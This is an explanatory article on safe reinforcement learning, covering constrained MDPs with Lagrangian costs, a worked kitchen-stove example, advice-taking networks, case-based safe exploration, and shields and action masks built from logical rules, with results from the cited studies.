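# Using Stored Safety Knowledge to Constrain What Reinforcement Learning Agents Do

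## How an agent chooses actions and where safety knowledge can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher scores. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots, traffic signals and language models. An agent finds out that an action does harm by taking it. A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, but a crash on a real road can do serious harm. Often the agent didn't need to learn about the hazard this way, because people already knew about it and had written it down.

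Safety knowledge is information about hazards that exists before the agent acts. It can be stored as past cases, logical rules, ordinary text, a graph that links hazards to remedies, or the weights of a trained model. To change what the agent does, nearly every method uses this knowledge to add information to the agent's observations, penalise unsafe behaviour, or remove some of the available actions.

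### States, actions and values

At each step, the environment is in a state s, which might include where the agent is, what it is carrying, and whether the stove is on. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. If the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, this process is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state. The policy may be a table but is now more often a neural network.

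The agent's aim is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for somewhat less: a discount factor γ, a little below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected size of that sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

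Q_π(s, a) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r_{t+1} | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ].

Leaving a kitchen may earn no immediate reward and still have a high action value, because it lets the agent reach the rest of the game.

An agent that knew the value of every action could choose the one with the highest value. A learning agent has only estimates, and to improve them it must sometimes try actions that look worse, some of which do damage.

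### A separate account for harm

The obvious way to discourage damage is to subtract something from the reward. Research on safe reinforcement learning often keeps a second number instead, the cost c(s, a), which records how unsafe a state or action is and stays apart from the reward. Let J_R(π) be the discounted total reward that policy π collects on average, and J_C(π) the discounted total cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, is then the problem

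maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget for cost. If there are several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost and its own budget. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, suggest making each cost an indicator: 1 whenever the agent shows a named behaviour, 0 otherwise. The designer can then state the budget as a rate (in lava on at most 1% of steps, say) without having to guess at a scale.

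Ordinary learning algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a constraint. The usual remedy is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

in which the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the weight on cost. For any given λ the term λd is a constant, so the agent can maximise L by maximising its ordinary return with r − λc in place of r. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, call r − λc the penalised reward. Existing learning algorithms can work on it with little change.

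That leaves the choice of λ. After each round of training the algorithm measures the cost of the current policy and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

with a small step size η. When cost is over budget, λ rises; when cost is under budget, λ falls and the agent can attend to its task. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as a learned price of violation, which is a good way to think of it. The recipe has hardly changed over the years: *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same alternation between a step for the policy and a step for λ.

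Tessler and colleagues change λ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can settle for each value of λ, and they prove that the procedure converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes that any policy whose cost cannot be lowered by small changes already satisfies the constraint. This is plausible for a robot with a torque limit, because it can always apply less torque. They concede that without this assumption, training may settle on a policy that breaks the constraint.

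### The stove

The score of an action is its value minus λ times its cost. For example, an agent in a text game is in a kitchen with the stove on and can choose from three actions. Leaving the kitchen has a value of 5, because the quest continues elsewhere, and a cost of 1, because the stove stays lit. Turning off the stove has a value of 3 and a cost of 0. Waiting has a value of 0 and a cost of 0.

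| Action | Value | Cost | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the kitchen | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Turn off the stove | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking away from the lit stove scores 5 − λ, and turning it off scores 3. The agent therefore walks away whenever the penalty λ is less than the 2 points it gains by leaving. At λ = 1, leaving scores higher, 4 to 3. At λ = 3, turning off the stove scores higher, 3 to 2. The two actions tie at λ = 2.

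The update rule can find λ during training. Suppose the budget is d = 0.5, so that the agent may leave the stove on in half of its visits, and the step size is η = 0.6. Training starts at λ = 0. The agent leaves the stove on, the cost is 1, and λ goes up by 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The agent leaves it on again at 0.3, at 0.6 and so on up to 1.8, which makes seven rounds with the stove on. Bista warns that Lagrangian training permits violations while λ is still adapting, and these seven rounds are an example. The seventh update brings λ to 2.1, and the agent turns the stove off. The cost is then 0, which is under budget, so λ falls back to 1.8 and the agent leaves the stove on once more. It then keeps alternating between off and on indefinitely.

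A smaller step size would make the swings in λ smaller without stopping the alternation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the objective for λ as one source of this behaviour. When the policy is fixed, that objective, λ(d − c), is linear in λ, so the best λ jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost rises above the budget. A common fix from control engineering damps the oscillation by making the update also depend on how far the cost currently exceeds the budget and how fast that excess is changing.

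The best policy for this budget leaves or turns the stove off with equal probability, for an average value of 4 and an average cost of exactly 0.5. Always turning the stove off earns only 3, and always leaving exceeds the budget. Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action per state, whereas a CMDP may need a randomised one.

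### Hints, costs and masks

A safety hint is a short statement of what would be safer to do now, such as "turn off the stove before you leave". A program produces it from the current state and the safety knowledge and adds it to the agent's observation. The hint helps the agent tell situations apart and leaves the rewards, costs and available actions unchanged. Suppose the stove is on in half of the visits, the game's text doesn't mention it, and turning the knob is worth 3 either way. Without a hint, every visit looks the same to the agent. Leaving has an expected cost of 0.5, so at λ = 3 it scores 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Turning the knob scores only 3, so the agent always leaves, even when the stove is on. With a hint that appears only when the stove is on, the agent turns the knob on those visits and leaves on the others. Its average score rises to 4 and its cost falls to zero.

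*SCPO* (2023) contains a similar case. An episode lasts ten steps, and the agent may incur a total cost of at most 5. It reaches this limit halfway through and must switch to the zero-cost action, but it can only guess when to switch if it cannot observe its running total. Adding the total to the observation solves the problem. However, an agent has no reason to act on a hint like this if it has never encountered one in training, or if neither reward nor cost ever favours the hinted action.

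Safety knowledge enters as a cost when a program compares the agent's behaviour with the knowledge and outputs a number c(s, a), such as 1 if the agent leaves while the stove is on. Simulators built for this research usually supply a ground-truth cost, which is correct by definition. In a real kitchen, somebody has to derive the cost from rules or text. This requires grounding, which means matching the word "stove" to something the agent observes and "leave" to something it can do. Grounding mistakes are hard to correct later. If the program fails to recognise the stove, the cost is 0, and no value of λ helps because λ multiplies the cost. Worse, the policy then appears to be below its cost limit, so the update rule lowers λ.

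A mask removes actions from the agent's options before it chooses. If the mask forbids leaving while the stove is on, the remaining scores are 3 and 0 for any λ, including λ = 0, so the agent turns off the stove from the first round. A shield removes or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs, before the agent carries them out. The replacement is a corrective command, a specific action in place of the agent's own choice.

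*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the main argument for blocking unsafe actions rather than penalizing them: larger rewards later can make up for a penalty now. If the room beyond the kitchen held a reward of 150, an agent penalized 100 for leaving would still have a net gain of 50, but the mask would still prevent it from leaving. The paper also notes a drawback of blocking, which is that people must understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. Another drawback is that no reward can override a mask, so a rule against leaving a lit stove would keep the agent in a kitchen that has caught fire.

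### What a limit on the average leaves open

The coin-tossing policy meets its budget exactly, but on any given visit the agent may still leave with the stove on. This can happen even when the algorithm works as intended, because J_C is an average, and a low average doesn't guarantee that the next action is safe.

For some hazards this is the wrong kind of limit. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A good record over the previous hundred glasses has no bearing on this one. Collision avoidance for cars is the same. They therefore replace the limit on the expected sum with a limit on every single transition,

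C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w at every step t.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, from a limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. A limit on expected cost still gives some protection over whole episodes because, by an inequality in the survey, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states in it. If the limit is 0.1 expected unsafe steps per episode, without discounting, then on average at least nine in ten episodes contain no unsafe steps. However, the limit doesn't guarantee which episodes will be safe, or that the agent's next action will be.

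A cost budget of zero seems to be the right way to state the safety requirement, but training with it can fail. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that if costs are never negative, J_C(π) = 0 means exactly that the agent never enters an unsafe state, whereas any positive budget permits some violations and forces the designer to pick an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), three methods that limit average cost failed to improve their policies on a stabilisation task when given a budget of zero, and still ended with a cost above zero. A method that corrects each proposed action using a learned estimate of its future cost did reach zero cost by the end of training, but Zhao and colleagues note that a formal guarantee would require the estimate to be perfect.

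The update rule may be part of the trouble. With d = 0, the term J_C(π) − d can never be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. This is harmless in the stove game, because λ climbs to 2.4 in four rounds and stays there. But in a task where an untrained agent cannot avoid every accident, each early accident raises λ permanently.

### Why a large fixed penalty can stop the agent from moving

A simpler design has no budget and no update rule. It subtracts a large fixed amount from the reward for every violation. In theory this can work, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large the amount must be. Treat an unsafe state as a trap that pays −C at every step from then on. Under the paper's assumptions an optimal policy always takes safe actions if

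C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^{H*} − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards and H* is the number of steps within which a state beyond rescue must turn into an unsafe one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed only about 0.11 if H* is 10, and 1.73 if H* is 100.

That result concerns an optimal policy when a perfectly safe action is always available. Suppose the agent burns itself in 5% of its attempts to turn the knob, at a cost of 1. At λ = 3, turning off the stove scores 3 − 0.15 = 2.85 and is still the best action. With a fixed penalty of 100, it scores 3 − 5 = −2 and leaving scores −95, so the agent does best by waiting, which scores 0, and the stove stays on. A novice burns itself more often, so a penalty that would suit a skilled agent can teach it to stop trying, and it then never collects the evidence that trying has become safer.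 Tessler and colleagues describe the same problem, in which an agent under a large penalty may attend only to the constraint early in training and keep doing so.

Their experiments with simulated robots show how hard it is to choose the weight λ in advance. The robots had to move forward while keeping average torque below 25%. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, a fixed λ of 0.1 gave a reward of −0.4 and a fixed λ of 100 gave −2.4. Torque was near 14%, well inside the limit, but the robot made no forward progress. An adaptive λ gave a reward of 1,547, with torque slightly over the limit at 26.7%. For the swimming robot, a fixed λ of 0.1 was too weak, and torque averaged 32.8%. For a walking robot, 0.1 kept torque within the limit and gave a higher reward than the adaptive method, 824 to 592. A fixed weight can therefore be the right one, but the designer learns this only after training.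 Roy and colleagues searched systematically for good weights in a navigation task, trying seven values per constraint. With two constraints, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that did the task well and satisfied the constraints. With three, none of 343 did.

Robots in other experiments have frozen in a similar way. In *Trajectory First* (2025), sharply higher collision penalties in a button-pressing task led one learning method to policies that never touched the button, with returns near zero. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that freezing also occurred under a budget, when a constrained method with a cost limit of 0.01 learned nothing about its task and settled on not moving. That paper's remedy adds learned information about how safe each state is to the agent's observation, so that a few early accidents do not lead it to avoid everything.

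Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the failure an inaction trap and attribute it more to how designers use penalties than to penalties themselves. When they trained agents on a penalty with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They then kept the task reward and attached penalties to specific actions that a program could check, such as destructive shell commands. A small language model trained this way to work at a command line committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 with the task reward alone, and issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4. Task completion was similar (roughly 10% against 12%, within the noise), so the gain was in avoiding harm. Their full method also gave a bonus for the safe alternative and began with a few scripted demonstrations of it. In separate tests, the penalty was unreliable without those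 additions. In the kitchen example, this would mean rewarding the agent for turning the knob as well as penalizing it for walking out.

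## Advice and stored cases in early reinforcement learning

Penalties and bonuses change an agent's behaviour only after it receives them. Two older methods supply knowledge before the agent has tried anything. One, from the 1990s, builds a person's advice into the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. The other, from 2012, stores situations that a safe controller has handled, and returns control to that controller whenever the agent's situation differs too much from the stored ones.

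### Turning advice into part of a network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer who watched an agent learn occasionally give it suggestions in a simple programming language. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the action values Q(s, a) from experience. A neural network calculated these estimates from a description of the current state, with one output for each action.

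They had introduced the method two years earlier. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a university lecture on that first version, gives an example of the advice. If an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north. Somebody must first define words like "near" and "west" in terms of the agent's inputs, which give the percentage of each sector of its surroundings that each type of object fills.

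The program then adds hidden units, which are nodes between the network's inputs and outputs. The technique comes from KBANN, an earlier method for turning logical rules into networks. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* explains that KBANN sets the weights so that, before any training, the network's outputs match the rules exactly. For example, suppose a unit represents a rule with two conditions. It adds 4 for each condition that holds, subtracts 6, and passes the total through an S-shaped function that gives a number between 0 and 1. With both conditions true, the total is 2 and the output is 0.88. With only one true, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12. A positive weight from this unit to "move east" therefore raises the estimated value of moving east when both conditions hold, and has little effect otherwise.

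Moving north afterwards requires memory, so the network also receives the first unit's value from the previous step and the action the agent has just taken. A second new unit becomes active if the first was active one step ago and the agent moved east, and it raises the value of moving north. Loops use the same mechanism, as in the advice that a surrounded agent should keep pushing and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

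### How the agent unlearns advice

Once the advice is in the network it consists of weights, and Q-learning adjusts them along with all the others. After each action the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ].

If the advised action turns out worse than the estimate, the bracket is negative and the update weakens the connections that raised the action's estimated value. Towell and Shavlik note that the rules inserted by KBANN do not need to be complete or correct, because ordinary training can refine them. Maclin and Shavlik's agent relied on the same process to remove the effects of poor advice.

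Whether training removes advice depends entirely on the reward. Suppose an adviser tells the agent in the kitchen to turn off the stove before it leaves, and the advice raises the estimated value of turning the knob from 3 to 6. Leaving is worth 5, so the agent turns the knob. But the lit stove has no cost attached, and turning the knob earns only the usual 3. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls to 5.70, 5.43, 5.19 and 4.97, and on its fifth visit the agent leaves without turning the knob. Learning removed sound advice because following it earned less than ignoring it. Advice about safety lasts only if the reward or a cost supports it. Harmful advice can disappear in the same way, but only after the agent has followed it several times.

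### What advice changed in the game

The experiments in the first version, Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, used a simple video game. Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review, describes a 7-by-7 grid on which the agent collects rewards, avoids obstacles and flees from enemies, which it can also eliminate. An episode ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps. Each advised agent trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. The comparison agent trained for all 3,000 without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

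| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four gains in total reward were statistically significant. The pattern across the columns is more informative because it suggests that the agents used the content of the advice. Advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number captured, and advice on being surrounded gave the longest survival. Still, 46 steps is far short of 500, so even the agents with the best survival advice usually got caught, which is harmless in a game but would be a poor record for a robot.

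Agents converged to about the same reward whether they received the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. The 1996 paper adds that later pieces of advice can bring further gains, and that the method does better than a naive way of using advice. Gustafson objects that extra units may themselves need extra training, and that the results don't show how much training the advice saves. That seems fair, since the table shows a better agent after the same number of episodes but doesn't measure how many episodes the advice saves.

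Shavlik's group continued to let the learner overrule advice. In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues made advice a soft constraint that the agent could follow, refine or ignore. They wanted good advice to speed up learning without bad advice slowing it down.

### A case base and a safe baseline

A few trials of bad advice could crash a helicopter. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) start instead from a controller that already does the task safely, though far from optimally, which they call the baseline behaviour. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), first copies the baseline and then searches for improvements close to the copied behaviour.

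The copy is a case base, a memory of cases of the form ⟨s_i, a_i, V(s_i)⟩. Each case holds a state, an action for that state, and an estimate of the total reward from there on. For a new state s, the program finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean distance d, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their variables. The risk rule is

ϱ(s) = 0 if min_j d(s, s_j) < θ, and ϱ(s) = 1 otherwise.

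When ϱ is 0, the state is known, and the agent uses the action of the nearest case. When ϱ is 1, the state is unknown, and the baseline supplies a corrective command. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.3 and the only stored state is (1, 1). The state (1.1, 1.2) is about 0.22 away, so the agent uses the stored case. The state (1.3, 1.4) is 0.5 away, so the baseline acts. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states while the baseline is running.

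The case base starts empty, so at first every state is unknown and the baseline chooses every action. Each time the baseline acts, the program stores the state and action as a new case. If the case base exceeds its size limit, the program deletes the least-used cases. In a car-parking task, the program was using stored cases for almost every step after 40 to 50 trials, and the car hit nothing while the program was copying the baseline.

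Recording everything the baseline does is a worse way to copy it than using the distance rule. García and Fernández tried recording everything with a simulated helicopter, storing 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, and the resulting policy crashed continuously. Small copying errors add up until the helicopter reaches a state unlike any in memory, where the nearest case is a bad guide. Under the distance rule, the baseline takes over at that point, and the program records how it recovers. With this rule, a memory limited to 49,735 cases was enough for a policy that didn't crash.

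### Exploring from known states

The second stage adds random noise to the stored actions, because an exact copy of the baseline would perform no better than the baseline. In a known state, the agent draws its action from a normal distribution centred on the stored action, with standard deviation σ. If the noise leads the agent into an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known one. García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter, since larger deviations lead further from known states.

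The program learns only from good episodes, those whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. In a known state it replaces the stored action with the new one if

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

is positive, meaning that the step went better than expected. It also adds the baseline's actions in unknown states as new cases, so the known region can grow or move. In the parking task, the baseline drove the long way round an obstacle. The agent first found a shorter path on the same side, then a still shorter one on the other side, and eventually deleted the old cases because it no longer used them.

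The four test tasks were parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter and running a company in a business simulator. Low σ gave little or no improvement on the baseline, while high σ gave a large improvement along with some accidents. In the parking task, σ = 0.0009 gave no collisions but rewards close to the baseline's. Raising σ to 0.09 gave the highest total reward, 3,053 over 500 trials (about 6.1 per trial, compared with 4.75 for the baseline), but also an average of 78.8 collisions. At σ = 0.9, collisions increased and reward fell.

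The helicopter results are the best evidence for the method. The baseline scored about −78,000 per episode, where values nearer zero are better. With medium noise (σ = 0.0009), there were no crashes in 5,000 episodes, and the total reward works out at roughly −36,000 per episode, less than half the baseline's loss. Raising σ to 0.009 improved the reward to about −15,100, but with some crashes. An evolutionary method that had won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition did slightly better, at about −14,300, but crashed significantly more often. In the business simulator, low and medium noise led to no bankruptcies, and the highest profits again came with a few.

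Because PI-SRL's distance rule measures unfamiliarity instead of danger, it needs no examples of failure and works from the first episode. García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with a method by Geibel and Wysotzki that defines risk as the probability of ending in an error state, such as a crash. That is closer to what people mean by risk, but the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to learn it. Learning this probability took about 3,000 episodes with the helicopter and 6,000 with the pole. In the business simulator, there were too few bankruptcies for the agent to learn it.

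However, a known state can still be close to a dangerous one. Early in the pole-balancing task, parts of the known region bordered states in which the pole falls, and small amounts of noise could push the agent into them. The high-noise runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, by which time the known region had shrunk towards the upright position.

### Who has the last word

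Both methods use knowledge from outside the agent's own trials, but they differ in how they handle conflicts between that knowledge and the agent's estimates. Advice in a value network is one influence on the estimates, and enough contrary reward will cancel it. In PI-SRL, reward can change a stored action, but in an unknown state the baseline chooses the action regardless of the agent's estimates. Nothing replaces a warning that the advised network unlearns, but when PI-SRL deletes a case and no other case is near enough, the state becomes unknown again and the baseline chooses the action there.

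This matches a distinction in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) between methods that change what the agent optimises, as a CMDP does, and methods that change how it explores. The second kind can prevent an accident the agent has never had, if the outside knowledge it uses is good. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) keeps to the second approach, combining a teacher's advice with the reuse of earlier policies.

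Advice-taking needs a competent adviser who can see what the agent is doing wrong and express the remedy in terms the agent's inputs can support. PI-SRL needs a safe baseline policy, and its results depend heavily on how safe that policy is. When García and Fernández started the helicopter from a policy that crashed occasionally, the agent still reached a near-optimal policy but crashed more while learning. When they started it from a policy that crashed in nearly every episode, it improved somewhat and then stopped improving. PI-SRL also needs conditions to stay the same. Raising the noise in the car's steering from 0.1 to 0.3 made the car hit the wall continually, even with σ at zero and a case base that had never caused a collision before.

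Choosing σ is also difficult. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage, so the designer may discover the limit only after exceeding it. They acknowledge this, and say that only the copying stage is completely safe.

The measure of distance may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulator. PI-SRL assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions there have similar effects. This is reasonable for a hovering helicopter, and García and Fernández deliberately chose tasks on which Euclidean distance had already worked. It is much less reasonable for the kitchen. Suppose the state consists of the agent's position and a variable that is 1 when the stove is on and 0 when it is off. If the baseline typically moves two units per step, θ is 2. A kitchen with the stove on is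 1 away from the same kitchen with the stove off, so it is within θ and counts as known, and the agent follows the stored case and leaves. A logical rule about the stove avoids this mistake because it tests that variable directly.

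## Logical rules that block, replace or penalise actions

A rule can test the right variable and still apply too late. If a rule against driving over a cliff takes effect only at the edge, the car can no longer stop. The rule has to restrict the car early enough for it to brake, which requires a program to work out where each action could lead.

### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do this calculation before training begins. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use little energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

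They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", where a step is one second. Two of the rules are

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The longer rule means that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

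The shield also needs a model of the environment, but the model can be coarse. Here it covers little more than the ranges for inflow and outflow, and leaves out probabilities and energy. It must still allow for everything the real tank can do.

A program combines the rules and the model into a game. In each round the environment does anything that the model permits, and the agent then picks an action. The program marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then marks every state from which the environment can force a loss whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it finds no more. If W is the set of remaining states, the shield allows action a in game state g, after observation l, whenever

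δ(g, l, a) ∈ W,

where δ gives the next state of the game. The game for the tank has 602 states.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, since the level could then reach only 97. The valve rule would then keep the valve open long enough for the level to reach 99 and then 101.

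Alshiekh and colleagues prove that as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, the agent never breaks a rule and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model and the events so far could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The guarantee ends if something happens that the model doesn't allow, such as a pipe bursting. The game counts such events as wins for the agent, so the shield then allows every action.

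### Masking, replacement and projection

A program that can identify safe actions can limit the agent's options before it chooses or correct its choice afterwards. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) distinguish action masking, replacement and projection in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot can move at up to 1 metre per second, but only speeds up to 0.6 are safe near a wall. Masking removes the higher speeds before the robot chooses. If the robot chooses 0.9, replacement substitutes a safe action, often a fixed fallback such as stopping, while projection substitutes the closest safe action, 0.6.

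Correcting an action often takes less computation than masking, because it requires finding only one safe action rather than the whole set. Jin and colleagues add that replacement is often the easiest to implement and did best in a recent benchmark. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for speeds but much less so for commands in a text game.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to learn when a shield replaces its unsafe action. The agent can penalise the unsafe action it proposed, and so learn to avoid it without ever carrying it out. Or it can credit the proposed action with the reward that the substitute earned, but then it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Either way, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions,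 from which the shield takes the first safe one.

Their experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shields for the grids, car and tank each took at most two seconds to compute. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for unsafe proposals found the best path. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented every rule violation and did not affect the agent's performance.

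In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator's internal state. The shield therefore didn't have to infer these facts from the image. A shield on a real submarine would depend on sensors for them.

### Changing what the agent observes

A rule can also change what the agent observes. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with replacement and masking on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the agent placed numbered cards on four piles, two ascending and two descending. The observation rule hid any card that fitted none of the piles. The replacement rule replaced an invalid move with the valid move that had the smallest difference between card and pile, and the mask removed invalid moves.

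Masking gave the highest rewards from the start. Hiding cards helped least, although it still beat having no rules. A card rarely fits none of the four piles and far more often fits only some of them, but hiding it doesn't indicate which ones.

The ranking of the methods changed in a grid puzzle where the agent had to collect 16 different items and picking up a duplicate ended the episode. Showing duplicates to the agent as walls gave the best final result. The mask on picking up duplicates worked faster at first, but it applied only when the agent stood in front of an item, so the agent could waste steps walking towards a duplicate. Showing duplicates as walls influenced the whole route, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids them, because the agent can still walk into the "wall" and pick up the duplicate. The mask and the replacement rule do exclude the forbidden action, as long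 as the rules are right.

### Overriding single choices in games

Shields like the one used for the tank require a program to solve a game in advance. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) uses much simpler rules about the agent's immediate surroundings. For example, if a car is close to the agent and directly north of it, moving up is unsafe.

These rules constrain ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. In "guided exploration", the program draws the random action only from those that break no rule. In "full guidance", it also checks the highest-valued action and replaces it with a random safe one if it breaks a rule. If every action breaks a rule, the program picks one at random.

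The table gives the highest reward that each agent reached in 25,000 training episodes, with human scores for comparison.

| Agent | Crossroad | Freeway | Frostbite | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | −0.8 | 27.3 | 358 | 2,780 | 1,155 |
| Guided exploration | 1.0 | 28.9 | 490 | 3,558 | 1,470 |
| Full guidance | 1.0 | 30.5 | 470 | 3,820 | 1,670 |
| Human | 1.0 | 29.6 | 4,335 | 6,952 | 1,669 |

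Rules increased the agents' reward in every game, and the agents also died or collided less often during training. In Crossroad, an agent that had no rules but lost a point for each collision did no better than one with neither rules nor a penalty. But Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which a good score requires staying alive, so the gains in reward may not carry over to tasks where the safe action earns less.

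Accidents also continued. The rules check only one step ahead, so the agent can still enter a position from which every move leads to a collision, the same failure as opening the valve at 95 litres. Deaths fell by less in some games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where Nikonova and colleagues say the agent needs to plan several steps ahead.

Other work puts rules into a network that training can adjust. *LOA* (2021) describes logical neural networks as combining neural learning with symbolic reasoning. Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, use one to give outside knowledge to an agent in text games. The network can serve as a shield, which rules out commands, or as a guide, which recommends them. A shield might exclude "go north" in a room with no north door. Their agent converged better than a baseline, but that doesn't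 measure how much harm the rules prevented. If training also adjusts the rules, a rule that brings little reward could lose influence, as advice did in Maclin and Shavlik's agent.

### Rules that change the reward

Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, leave every action available and use rules to change the reward. They write each rule in first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind, such as

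φ(s) = for every hazard i: lb ≤ ‖s − hazard_i‖.

This requires the agent to stay at least a distance lb from every hazard. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The program tests the rule on the predicted state ŝ and adds the result to the reward r_env from the environment:

r = r_env + r_con, where r_con = 1 if φ(ŝ) holds and 0 otherwise.

The paper describes r_con as the degree to which a state satisfies the rule, evaluated with p-norms, a family of distance measures. If the required distance from a hazard were 0.5 metres, a graded reward would give an agent 0.4 metres away a better score than one that had hit the hazard, but the formula above gives both 0.

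Barez and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to press a button while avoiding hazards. They compared it with the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The satisfaction score is 1 if the agent always keeps to the constraints.

| Method | Return | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| TRPO | 1.00 | 0.42 |
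| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| System III | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The PPO-Lagrangian row is doubtful because, unlike the other rows, it doesn't match the averages of the paper's results for individual robots, which are about 0.53 for return and 0.65 for satisfaction. TRPO-Lagrangian is the better comparison, and System III beat it on both measures. However, the agents in these tests learned from r_con alone, without r_env, and the r_con formula covered distance to the goal button as well as to the hazards. The tests therefore don't show what happens when a separate task reward outweighs the single point for obeying a rule.

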